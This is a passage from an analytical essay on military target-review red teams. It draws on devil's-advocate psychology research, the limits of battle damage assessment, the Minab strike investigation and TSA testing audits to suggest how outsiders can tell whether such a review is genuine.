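The Pentagon's proposed definition of a red team included acting as a devil's advocate. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that this role is less effective than it seems. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant believed she was discussing a compensation case with other people, but the researchers had written all the others' arguments in advance. Two of the supposed partners shared her preference for a low award, and in some groups a third argued for a high one. His arguments were always the same, but some participants learned that this was his real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked him to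 play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any devil's advocate, whether or not the group knew the advocate's own opinion.

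This is a good reason not to rely on one officer assigned to disagree in meetings, because colleagues can discount an objection they think the speaker does not believe. It is much weaker evidence against a red team that searches files. The experiments measured how other people's thinking changed, whereas a school listed in a register is there whether or not the reviewer was assigned to look for it. The results also favour letting reviewers say when they have found nothing wrong. If they had to object to every entry, officers could not tell which objections the reviewers believed.

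### What a strike can teach the reviewers

A strike sometimes reveals whether the target matched its description in the file, and the red team should get the result quickly. If a strike hit the wrong place, staff should check the review record to see whether anyone examined the entry, objected to it or overrode an objection. They should also hold other entries that share its source or signature, as after any confirmed error. They can then use the case to improve the ranking of risky entries and to give later reviewers a realistic test.

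Battle damage assessment, the usual assessment after a strike, is poorly suited to measuring whether the review catches errors. It measures whether the weapon worked, whether it hit the intended target and what effect it had on the enemy. A missile that lands precisely on a school listed as a barracks can pass the first two tests. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessments based on aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. Reviewers who relied only on such video would think their lists were far more accurate than they were. They also need reports from residents, hospitals, journalists and aid groups.

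Minab shows how this information can fail to reach the people who need it. The first two stages of the damage assessment took about a week. The third, in which analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July 2026, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One of Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. Only a handful of officers could see what service members had said in interviews, although those interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

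A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a body with no part in the strike. That is a sound reason to keep the question of blame separate, but it does not explain why reviewers could not receive a short technical notice about the faulty record and a list of other entries that shared its source. Delay matters because the same mistake can remain in other target files until someone traces the fault.

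Militaries can also lose lessons between wars. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues report that using incident data had helped US forces in Afghanistan, but that they did not carry the practice into the later campaign against Islamic State. When the rate of harm rose there, commanders made no operational changes.

### What an outsider could look for

Someone outside the command, such as a legislator, an auditor or a journalist, cannot inspect the target list but could still look for signs that the review is real.

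| Evidence | Working review | Formality | What a command could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Filled posts, with members who do not report to the officer approving targets | Vacant posts, or members who also prepare nominations | Number of posts and the reporting line |
| Coverage | Records show which entries had a full challenge | Every entry carries the same mark of approval | Share of the list examined, after a campaign |
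| Catch rate | Outsiders test it, and reviewers miss some errors | No test, or a perfect score every time | One overall rate each year |
| Holds | Some remove a nomination and others prove unjustified | None, or officers lift nearly all within minutes | Totals and outcomes, after a campaign |
| Time | Difficult files take longer | Nearly every file takes the same few minutes | Average time, after a campaign |
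| Overrides | Written reasons address the particular objection | The same phrase appears in case after case | The share overridden |
| Mistaken strikes | Staff correct the record and search for similar entries | Findings stay with a few officers | A report without secret sources |

Some details should stay secret, because if a command published the kinds of error its reviewers miss most often, an enemy could use them to disguise a depot. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, keeps the pass mark for its test images secret. Inspectors and legislators with security clearance could still see a command's full results, including individual overrides. For mistaken strikes, Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues recommend public reports that describe the investigation, the evidence consulted, the findings and the steps to prevent a repeat.

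Publishing a figure also gives staff a reason to improve the figure instead of the review, so it matters who does the measuring. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat undercover tests that its local staff had carried out at 40 airports. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), the Government Accountability Office's testimony to a Senate committee, reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of these airports. The people who test a red team should come from outside the headquarters whose targets it reviews.

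Grover also found that nearly 14% of airports sent in no results from their test images in fiscal year 2013. Officials said testing had stopped at some airports between fiscal years 2009 and 2012 because the software did not work on new X-ray machines. The agency had no regular process for identifying airports that had sent nothing. An outsider who asks a command for its catch rate should therefore also ask how many headquarters supplied figures and what happened at the others.
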